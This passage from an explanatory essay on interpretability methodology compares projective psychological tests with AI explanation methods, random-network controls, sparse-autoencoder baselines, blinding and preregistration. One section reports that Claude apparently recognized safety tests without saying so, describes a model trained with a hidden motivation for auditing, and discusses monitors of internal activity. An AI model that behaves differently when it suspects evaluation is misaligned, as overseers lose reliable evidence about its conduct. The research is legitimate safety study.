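The Rorschach's defenders have since produced stronger evidence. In 2013, Joni Mihura and three colleagues published meta-analyses of 65 scores from the Comprehensive System. On average, the scores correlated at 0.27 with external criteria such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, but at only 0.08 with people's descriptions of themselves. They rated the support for 30 scores as good or excellent and for 10 as modest. The other 25 had little or no support, or no relevant studies. Scores for perception and thinking did best, much as the critics had found in 2000.

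In a 2015 response, Wood, Garb, Lilienfeld and two colleagues accepted the meta-analyses as an accurate summary of the published research and dropped their earlier call for a moratorium on using the test in practice. But when they added unpublished dissertations to the analyses of four scores, the correlations fell, which they took as a sign of publication bias. Mihura's team replied that this reanalysis contained errors and omitted studies, and that their own checks had found no such bias. The two sides still disagreed about many scores for emotion and personality, but both accepted that the Rorschach can detect disordered thinking.

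Some defenders have also changed the test. Under the Comprehensive System, a person who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something morbid as a person who gives 14, so talkative people can look more disturbed. In 1989, Meyer proposed asking for exactly two answers to each card. In 2011, Meyer, Mihura and others introduced a system that asks for two or three. An AI researcher who searches thousands of features for signs of a trait faces a similar problem, because a longer search will turn up more apparent signs even if the model lacks the trait.

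### Patients and networks

This history gives AI researchers reason to doubt any interpretation supported mainly by expert agreement. It does not show that their interpretations are as poor as the signs clinicians saw in drawings. A feature visualization is calculated directly from the network, whereas a drawing is at best an indirect product of a patient's personality.

Researchers can also switch off a unit in a network, run the network again on the same inputs and see exactly which outputs change, whereas a psychologist cannot remove a patient's suspiciousness and ask for another drawing. Psychological tests are also difficult to repeat. In several studies, TAT scores for achievement motivation correlated at only about 0.3 with the same people's scores a few weeks later. Defenders of the test argued that people felt obliged to invent new stories the second time. A network with fixed weights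 is not affected by an earlier run unless someone includes that run in the input.

These advantages help only if researchers use them and make interpretations precise enough to be proved wrong. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe how some clinicians protected the TAT from contrary evidence. They took violent stories from an aggressive person as a sign of aggression, and violent stories from a meek person as a sign of aggression that the person was afraid to express. An AI researcher could defend the label on a supposed "deception" feature in a similar way. If switching the feature off made the model more honest, the researcher could take that as confirming the label, and if nothing changed, the researcher could say that other features had taken over. Such compensation does happen in networks, so this explanation might be true, but the researcher would need to test it separately.

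## What interpretability methods report on random networks

AI researchers can build a network that has learned nothing and run their method on it. This is a stricter comparison than the one psychologists make when they compare a patient's Rorschach score with those of healthy people.

### How the control works

A random-network control has four steps:

1. Run the method on a trained network and record the result.
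2. Copy the network's structure but fill it with random weights, so that nothing from training remains.
3. Run the same method on the copy, with the same inputs and settings.
4. Compare the two results.

One random network could give a freak result, so it is better to make several. If b out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, points out that 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

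If a method gives similar results on trained and random networks, those results are not evidence that the trained network learned anything. They could still be true, just as a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kg is right about people who weigh 70 kg, even though nobody can learn their weight from it. If the results differ, the method responds to the weights, but its explanations may still be wrong. A program that turned the weights into a colourful pattern would also give a different result for every network.

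Researchers can also randomize only part of a network. If a method gives the same result when only the first layer keeps its trained weights, training in the later layers did not produce that result.

### Saliency maps of randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to Inception v3, a network that names the objects in photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the saliency maps from each stage with the originals.

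| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a small change to the pixel would change the output | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | By region, using the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | By multiplying a gradient, or an average of several, by the pixel's brightness | The outline stayed visible, but the signs changed |
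| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but ignoring negative values at each layer | The map barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | By multiplying Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation scores | The map barely changed |

The multiplication explains why outlines survive in gradient × input. The score of pixel i is

E_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

where x_i is the pixel's brightness and S is the network's score for the class. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has a brightness of 0, so its score is also 0 whatever the weights are. The map will therefore show the shape of the digit even if the network is random. The weights do affect whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, and these signs lost their relation to the original ones almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. A heatmap that shows only the size of the scores hides this change.

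Guided backpropagation seems to trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a very small network with a single filter. In a plain area of an image, neighbouring pixels produce the same pattern of active units and get the same score. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. The researchers warned that people who take such edges as the reason for a network's answer risk confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits their existing beliefs.

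In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so they had learned no general connection between images and labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer.

The study had no human participants, so it shows that these maps could mislead people but not how often they do. A map that keeps its outline may still be useful. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, Integrated Gradients helped people predict the leaf classifier's output, perhaps because the scores within the outline depended on the network.

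### Criticism of the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, the object's outline and the evidence for the network's answer are in the same place, so a correct map of a trained network may look like an edge map of a random one. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced different maps for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this version of the test, which gave the researchers no reason to prefer either method.

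*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result. It found that all the tested methods that don't modify the gradients were sensitive to randomization.

A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on some images, but a plausible map it produces for a single-object photograph is poor evidence about what the network learned. Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much when a method passes, which shows only that its maps depend on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomizing the weights greatly changed its saliency maps, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

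### How researchers find, name and score features

Researchers have run similar controls on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features. The activity in one layer is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where each d is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature at the moment. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the approximation close while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some versions penalize the total of the strengths, and others allow only a set number of active features, such as 32.

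An autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name. A program therefore collects the passages that activate each feature most strongly and gives them to a language model, which writes a short description such as "legal terms". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which other passages activate the feature. This is a forward simulation test with a language model in place of the person.

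### Features of random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) when it enters the model.

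For each autoencoder, they scored the descriptions of 100 features. The score is the probability that a real activation ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. The similarity therefore holds in many settings but not all.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens, using entropy:

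H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the feature's activation that falls on one token. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread equally over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it tended to stay low, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. The description scores did not reflect this difference. A feature for a single word can score as well as a feature for a complicated idea, and may be easier to describe.

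### Labels that are true of the text

One could reply that the descriptions of the random models' features were correct. If the description "the word 'bank'" predicts when a feature is active in new passages, the researcher has found a real pattern, unlike someone who sees a face in noise.

There is a good mathematical reason to expect such patterns. Suppose the activity entering a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

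Wx = (WD)z

The multiplication changes the directions but not z. If the word "bank" had its own feature before the multiplication, it still has one afterwards. A real layer also includes non-linear steps, which this equation leaves out. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps may preserve this kind of structure or add to it, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

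Another of their controls supports the reply. When they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the description scores fell close to chance. The high scores of the other random models therefore depended on real regularities in the text.

This supports the descriptions as accounts of when a feature is active. It doesn't show what the model learned, because the random model responds to "bank" without having learned anything about banks. It also doesn't show that a model uses the feature. For example, a feature in a trained model might be active whenever the text mentions poison but have no influence on whether the model refuses to answer. It would then be wrong to say the feature is how the model detects danger, even though the label "poison" accurately describes the text.

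### Randomizing part of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth 43%. The recovered features were mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

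The researchers then tested real activity, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first had random directions that training could not change, and the second had random directions that training could adjust within a limit. In the third, the part that determines when each feature is active had fixed random weights and a trainable threshold.

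| Measure | Fully trained | Adjustable random directions | Fixed random directions | Random detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of features above 0.70 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing the model's facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

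The first row comes from a different autoencoder design than the others, and the settings vary.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders. On most measures, this is true only of the version with adjustable directions, which is less random than it sounds. The limit required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one. A direction can satisfy this by being

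0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

so its similarity to a useful learned direction can reach 0.6. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This version could therefore have learned a great deal. The versions with fixed random parts are better controls, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

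### Where learned features do better

The editing test is the most informative because it measures a feature's effect on the model's output. In one example, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

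By this definition, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change no facts. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.22 to 0.24 above this baseline, and the one with fixed random directions scored only 0.07 to 0.12 above it. Learned directions therefore improved the score at least about twice as much as random ones.

Trained language models have also done better than random ones in some tests. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure about chess games from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be a rare and distinct ingredient of the input the way a word is. A random network that only passes on the structure of its input would not reveal such a concept. They also cite work by Trenton Bricken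 and colleagues in which description scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones.

These results suggest that the random-network findings mainly cast doubt on the scores. Heap's and Korznikov's teams both say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not showing that autoencoders find nothing.

### One unit with two meanings

The passages researchers choose can also make a description misleading. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to encode different concepts in different datasets.

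Looking only at the examples that activate a unit most can produce this illusion. Suppose a unit adds two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much a sentence is about sport and one for how much doubt it expresses. In a collection of newspaper reports, the sport score might range from 0 to 10 while few sentences express any doubt, so the ten sentences that activate the unit most will all be about sport. In a collection of health questions, few sentences mention sport but many express doubt, so the top ten will all express doubt. A researcher with only one of the collections would label the unit "sport" or "doubt" and have no reason to suspect a problem, because the label would fit all ten examples.

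Even a random unit's top examples may have something in common. Similar sentences tend to produce similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble one another. A person can then find a theme in them, much as the Chapmans' students found signs in randomly paired drawings, although here the examples may really share the theme. It is a mistake to assume that the theme also describes how the unit behaves on other text.

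Researchers would catch many of these mistakes by looking at several datasets and at examples with moderate activation. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments on image networks, synthetic images that helped people recognize the photographs with the most extreme activations were almost useless for photographs with slightly less extreme ones.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal was significantly related to the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contained only noise, about 500 would pass a significance threshold of 0.05.

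The paper reports a similar test in which 300 sentences from film reviews were fed to a version of BERT with random weights. Parts of the random network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05, when the analysis deliberately omitted the correction. A probe, the kind of simple formula that Altmeyer and colleagues fitted to a model's activity, also predicted the sentiment to some extent.

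A standard correction handles this case. According to the paper, results that are far better than chance but no better than on a random network are harder to deal with. For example, a sentiment probe could do well because even a random network represents "awful" and "delightful" differently. No correction for chance would remove that result, and only a comparison with a random network would show that it didn't require training.

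The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result comes from chance or changes with the dataset or settings. The salmon is an example.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. LIME's separate word scores, for instance, could not represent "not funny".
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
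- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** a probe shows that information about sentiment is present, and a researcher claims that the network uses it.

### When several explanations fit

The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, because more data of the same kind will not solve it. It treats an explanation e as a simple model that answers questions about the network, such as what would happen if a certain unit were off. The explanation's error is

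L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is identifiable only if a single e has the lowest error. If researchers ask too few questions, several can tie.

Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever unit A or unit B is active, and both are active on every input a researcher tries.

| Units switched off | Actual answer | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
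|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A and B | no | no | no | no |

A researcher who suspects that unit A is responsible might switch off B, see that the answer is still "yes", and conclude that A is responsible. Another who suspects B could switch off A and be just as convinced. Each explanation predicts the right answer in three of the four rows. Switching off each unit separately would rule out both explanations, and switching off both together would then show that the network needs at least one of them.

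The paper cites an exhaustive study of very small networks by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't always leave only one, because several could be equally simple. Large networks have too many parts for anyone to try every combination, so the study is strong evidence that the problem exists but weaker evidence about how often it affects claims about large models. Some questions may have a single answer that a few well-chosen interventions would reveal.

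### Faulty methods and faulty readings

Random-network controls test interpretability methods, not the people who read the explanations. In Heap's study, language models both wrote and scored the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues looked through some of the best-scoring features themselves and saw abstract themes such as "words expressing kindness" even with partly random autoencoders, but this was a brief check, not an experiment on readers.

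One can separate the two kinds of failure by asking whether a perfectly careful reader would make the same mistake. If a map looks almost the same for trained and random networks, the method is at fault, because nobody can tell from the map alone which kind of network produced it. But if a reader learns from a correct description that a feature responds to "bank" and concludes that the model understands finance, the mistake is the reader's. Top examples involve both failures, because the procedure omits most of the unit's behaviour and the reader then assumes that the omitted part is similar.

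A study of how people interpret features would show them unlabeled features from trained and random models and ask them to tell the two apart. Poor performance would mean that the features' apparent meaning was not a reliable sign of learning. It would not by itself show over-interpretation, since people might correctly identify a simple pattern in both. To test for over-interpretation, the researchers would also need to ask what people believed the pattern showed about the model.

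### Turning internal activity into text

Newer tools describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but also give people more to misinterpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns the original model's activity into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

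The reward does not directly require the text to be true. The two copies could learn to use some phrases as a code, as Jacovi and Goldberg's classifiers could have used word positions, or to include a false detail because it helps the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text nevertheless became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with other methods. But Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the tool sometimes invents details. In one case it described the input as containing phrases like "Wearing my white jacket", which were not there. People can check such claims against the input, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements.

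One such theme was that Claude, Anthropic's model, seemed to recognize safety tests without saying so. The tool's descriptions contained signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. That low rate shows that the tool doesn't produce such descriptions for everything. But tests look more artificial than real conversations, so a description such as "This feels like a constructed scenario" might partly describe the input rather than a belief that affected the model's behaviour. Changing the suspected belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes would help separate these possibilities.

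The tool has also helped investigators find more than they could with other methods. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motivation and asked automated investigators to identify it. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, even without access to the data that had created the motivation, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The tool's text therefore contained useful information, though most attempts still failed.

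Other tools output single words or concepts instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's later output. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. It also filters out spurious words after the calculation. This should make the results easier to read, but readers then need another way to check that the remaining words are right.

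In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey's reason is that more capable models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the reasoning trace and the answer may miss problems. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

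## How an evaluation can guard against the researcher's expectations

A random-network control can expose a faulty interpretability method, but it does not stop a researcher's hope for a particular answer from influencing what they examine and how they describe it. Psychologists and biologists have measured how much such hopes can change results.

### Evidence that expectations alter results

In an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963, 12 psychology students each taught five rats to run a maze. All the rats were of the same strain, but by Rosenthal's later account, six students heard that their rats came from a line bred for brightness, and the other six that theirs would probably be poor at mazes for genetic reasons. The students with supposedly bright rats recorded better performance. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born,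 2024) describes a later version in which rats learned to press a lever. The "bright" rats did better in all five classes, though the difference was significant only when Rosenthal's team pooled the classes (p = 0.02).

These experiments can't show how the students' expectations affected the results. The students may have misjudged what the rats did, or they may have handled the "bright" rats more gently, so that those rats really learned faster.

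The sharpest dispute was over a similar study with people. Students showed volunteers photographs of neutral faces and asked them to rate, from −10 to +10, whether each person had recently failed or succeeded. Students who expected an average rating of +5 obtained 4.05, and those who expected −5 obtained −0.95. Other psychologists, most notably T. X. Barber, could not replicate this. Rosenthal replied that a non-significant replication need not differ significantly from the original, and that the combined results still suggested an effect, though probably a smaller one (Holtz, 2021, *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*).

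Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, objected that a true experiment compares two conditions, so a bias that raises both equally leaves the difference unchanged. Chow had 20 students collect ratings of smiling and sad faces from 146 people. Smiling faces scored higher than sad ones by 4.06 points when students expected an average rating of +5, by 4.21 when they expected 0 and by 3.33 when they expected −5, and these differences did not vary significantly. But smiling and sad faces are less ambiguous than neutral ones. The students also had no expectation about the difference between smiling and sad faces, whereas a researcher comparing a new interpretability method with an old one usually has an expectation about how they will differ.

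Born describes a test that better isolates observation. After training, 157 veterinary students scored friendly and hostile behaviour in two versions of the same video of pigs, one of them mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. The students believed that one version showed pigs bred to be sociable. They recorded more friendly acts and fewer hostile ones for the "sociable" pigs, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

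### What blinding changes

Blinding means hiding from researchers which group each item belongs to. In *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, Dukkipati, Chihi and colleagues (2017) studied the size of certain synapses in mice with a form of the nerve disease ALS. When the same person measured the same tissue slices unblinded and blinded, the synapses looked about 20% smaller in sick mice than in healthy ones in the unblinded measurements (p = 0.0017), but the blinded measurements showed no difference.

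Larger comparisons mostly find differences in the same direction. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, with one blinded and one unblinded in each pair. Effects were about 27% larger in the unblinded experiments. This is a correlation, since unblinded studies may differ in other ways. But a medical review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, looked at trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes, and concluded that unblinded assessors probably overestimate the benefits of treatment.

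The effect of blinding assessors depends on what they are judging. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no effect when it combined objective outcomes, such as deaths, with subjective ones. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone, the ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 0.64. If blinded assessors found that a treatment made no difference to the odds of a bad outcome, unblinded assessors would seem to find that it cut those odds by 36%. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found the size and direction of such bias unpredictable, so researchers can't correct for it afterwards by subtracting a standard amount.

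A study can reach the right conclusion despite some bias if the effect is large. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a review of research on aggression between ants, concluded that most unblinded results were sound because the effects were much larger than the difference between blinded and unblinded studies. Many studies of AI explanations are more vulnerable to bias because they rely on subjective judgements and look for differences of a few percentage points.

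### From a hunch to a published feature

Suppose a researcher expects a language model to have a feature for flattery, uses a sparse autoencoder to find one, and publishes the result. That expectation could have influenced at least five of the researcher's decisions.

#### Choosing the unit

A researcher who searches 50,000 features for one that resembles flattery will probably find one. That may suggest a hypothesis, but it doesn't show how well the method describes features in general. To support a general claim, the researcher should first write down which kinds of features to exclude, then have a program pick from the rest at random.

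In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the researchers removed features that were almost always or almost never active, or that responded more to backgrounds, then drew 1,000 at random from those with enough test images. Their results therefore apply to that pool. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used a narrower pool, drawing its 30 neurons from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Five medical experts read descriptions of the neurons and predicted whether they would be active on particular passages. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages (90%), but accuracy could be much lower for a typical neuron.

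#### Choosing the examples

If the researcher names the feature after reading 20 passages, those passages will fit the name. The researcher can guard against this by setting other passages aside beforehand and testing the name on them. These should include passages that activate the feature moderately and near misses, such as sincere praise. Otherwise, the name "flattery" will pass the test even if the feature responds to any compliment.

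Researchers also need to choose the rule for drawing examples in advance. Dukkipati and colleagues found that one way of sampling synapses made them look 8% smaller in sick mice, while another made them look 16% larger. Both differences were statistically significant.

#### Naming the feature

Someone who is looking for flattery is a poor choice to name the feature. At least two people should name it without knowing the hypothesis or each other's answers, and they should be allowed to answer "no clear pattern."

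In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of a system's interpretations of 40 features without seeing the system's own scores. They agreed on whether the interpretation passed for 37 of the 40. But agreement doesn't show that their ratings were correct. Graphologists also agree with one another, and two specialists in the same field may share the same expectations.

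Blinding can produce results unfavorable to the developers' own method. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a compressed kind of autoencoder and had language models judge features labeled only with anonymous codes. The judges found a nameable concept in all 25 features from an ordinary autoencoder but in only 21 of 25 from the most compressed version. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the compressed version's features were also rated less coherent. Based on both results, the researchers reported that extreme compression makes features harder to interpret.

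#### Judging the fit

A judge who knows which explanation the researcher favours may rate it more generously. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) guarded against this by labelling the work of two language models "Agent A" and "Agent B" when showing it to annotators. It varied which model each letter stood for, so an annotator who came to prefer A would not favour the same model throughout.

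In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images of 100 random features without knowing which method had made them. The researchers' own method scored best with every kind of rater. However, images from different methods can look different enough to recognize, so hiding the methods' names may not fully prevent bias. The raters also judged how clear the images were, not whether they accurately represented the network.

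Researchers can test more directly whether a description is true by mixing it with decoys, which are descriptions of other features, and asking the judge to rate how well each one fits the same passages. If the description being tested is "flattery" and it scores no better than a decoy such as "legal terms", the judge's approval is not evidence that the description is correct.

#### Deciding when to stop

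Researchers who keep collecting data until the result is significant are more likely to find a false effect. If they check after each fifth of the planned data and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, their false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Holman and colleagues point out that researchers can do this only if they know which group each item belongs to.

Trying several analyses has a similar effect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text collection, sampling method and prompt wording together explained more of the variation in feature scores than the autoencoder's design did. A researcher who tries a few settings and reports the best could therefore make either of two autoencoders score higher than the other.

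Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to change their hypothesis or methods to fit the results. Before collecting data, they deposit a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the sample size, the exclusions and the main analysis. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were not in the plan.

### A preregistered test of automated scores

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used several of these safeguards to examine the scores language models give to descriptions of features. In one common test, a scorer reads a description and some passages with certain words or word fragments marked, then says whether the marked parts fit the description. Chen asked whether a simple rule could pass this test without using the description.

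The program that prepared the passages had marked an average of 3.6 items in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models. That rule relied on inside information, the number of marks in the inactive passages, but Chen then searched the data for a rule that didn't need it and found one that was right 90.5% of the time.

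A rule found this way might fit only the data that suggested it. Chen therefore stopped changing the rule, registered a prediction, and tested the rule on 500 new features. It was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the clue, the score of the one original scorer available for retesting changed by only 0.001. But a score of 84% was not enough to establish that the scorer had used the description. Researchers can test this by shuffling the descriptions, so that the scorer is given descriptions of other features. On passages without the positional clues, one scorer's estimates of 49 features' activity had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.331 when it was given the real descriptions and 0.013 when it was given the shuffled ones.

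Chen also registered a test of whether clues in the data change which features rank highest, and found no effect. To check whether the test could detect one, Chen planted a clue in half of the features and reran the test 200 times. It failed to detect the planted clue every time. As Chen acknowledges, the null result is therefore very weak evidence that the rankings are sound.

### The case for claims that can fail

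Blinding and preregistration are of little use if no result could count against the hypothesis. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that inspecting pictures can become "a Rorschach test for a researcher". They show how to improve a vague claim about neurons that respond selectively to one kind of thing:

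| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network works. |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, the network should contain selective neurons. |
| Average | If accuracy depends on selective neurons, switching them off should reduce it. |
| Strong | Switching off neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and more so for the more selective neurons. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, switching off a combination that represents curves should do more damage. |

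Nobody can refute the first version, because "foundation" has no agreed meaning. The second could fail but probably won't, since a large network is likely to contain some selective neurons by chance. The last predicts where the damage will occur and how large it should be, and includes a rival explanation that predicts a different result.

Leavitt and Morcos give an example of why this matters. Researchers found a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. When others later switched it off, the network still classified sentiment almost as well.

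One objection to preregistration is that researchers can't register a prediction about a feature they haven't yet imagined. They usually find new phenomena by exploring, and requiring strong hypotheses from the start could make them look only where they already know what to expect. Holtz similarly worries that preregistration in psychology might steer researchers towards duller hypotheses and give them an excuse to dismiss useful criticism that comes from case studies or plain reasoning.

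Leavitt and Morcos accept much of this. They call intuition an essential first step and object only to leaving it unverified. Chen's work shows how intuition and verification can be combined. The rule that needed no inside information came from exploration and was then put to a test it could have failed. Firm predictions can also help exploration. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, the researchers set numerical pass marks before the analysis, and they say three of their most useful results came from clear failures. With vaguer standards, they might have reinterpreted those failures as partial successes.

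### A complete study design

The following design tests whether saliency maps lead people to over-interpret an image classifier.

1. **Plant the answer.** Train several classifiers to tell terns from gulls, each with a different known shortcut, such as the background or a coloured patch on the wing. Edit the shortcut alone in some photographs and check that the classifier's answer changes.
2. **Make the explanations.** Prepare real maps, shuffled maps that belong to other photographs with the bird in a similar place, and maps made by the same method from a network with random weights. Check that the real maps highlight the shortcut.
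3. **Assign people at random.** Each person studies 16 photographs and one classifier's answers, with one kind of map or none.
4. **Test without maps.** For each of 20 new photographs, the person says whether the classifier will answer "tern" and gives a confidence from 50% to 100%. The classifier answers "tern" for half of the photographs and is wrong about half of each kind of bird, so knowledge of birds is no help.
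5. **Ask for the rule.** The person describes what the classifier uses, or chooses "I can't tell", and says whether this is a guess or something they learned from what they saw.
6. **Score blind.** Two people who don't know which group each participant was in compare the stated rules with the planted one. The analyst sees the groups only as A, B, C and D until the registered analysis is finished.

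As in the placebo studies, the control groups separate the effect of the real maps' content from everything else that might help.

Confidence given as a percentage can be compared directly with accuracy. A person who is 75% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

### What over-interpretation would look like

These invented results would be strong evidence of over-interpretation:

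| | Accuracy | d′ | Mean confidence | Stated a wrong rule as learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 60% | 0.51 | 62% | 25% |
| Shuffled maps | 59% | 0.46 | 73% | 42% |
| Random-network maps | 60% | 0.51 | 74% | 44% |
| Real maps | 61% | 0.56 | 75% | 45% |

Real maps raised confidence by 13 points but accuracy by only 1. Maps that contained nothing about the trained classifier raised confidence almost as much, so people were responding to the display rather than its content. The most important figure is the 45% in the bottom row, up from 25%. The real maps correctly marked the shortcut, so this rise came from how people read them. A typical mistake might be to see the wing highlighted and conclude that the classifier uses the wing's shape, when it uses the coloured patch.

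As with Baer's shifted heatmaps, the 42% and 44% may be partly due to misleading maps rather than participants' misreading. The scorers should also record whether the maps each participant saw pointed to the rule.

If the real maps raised both accuracy and confidence but the random-network maps did not, the real maps would be informative, though some people might still have misread them. If both kinds of map raised accuracy equally, people may have benefited from looking harder at the bird. If people only became more willing to say "tern", d′ would stay about the same. If nothing changed, people may have ignored the maps.

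### How many people the study needs

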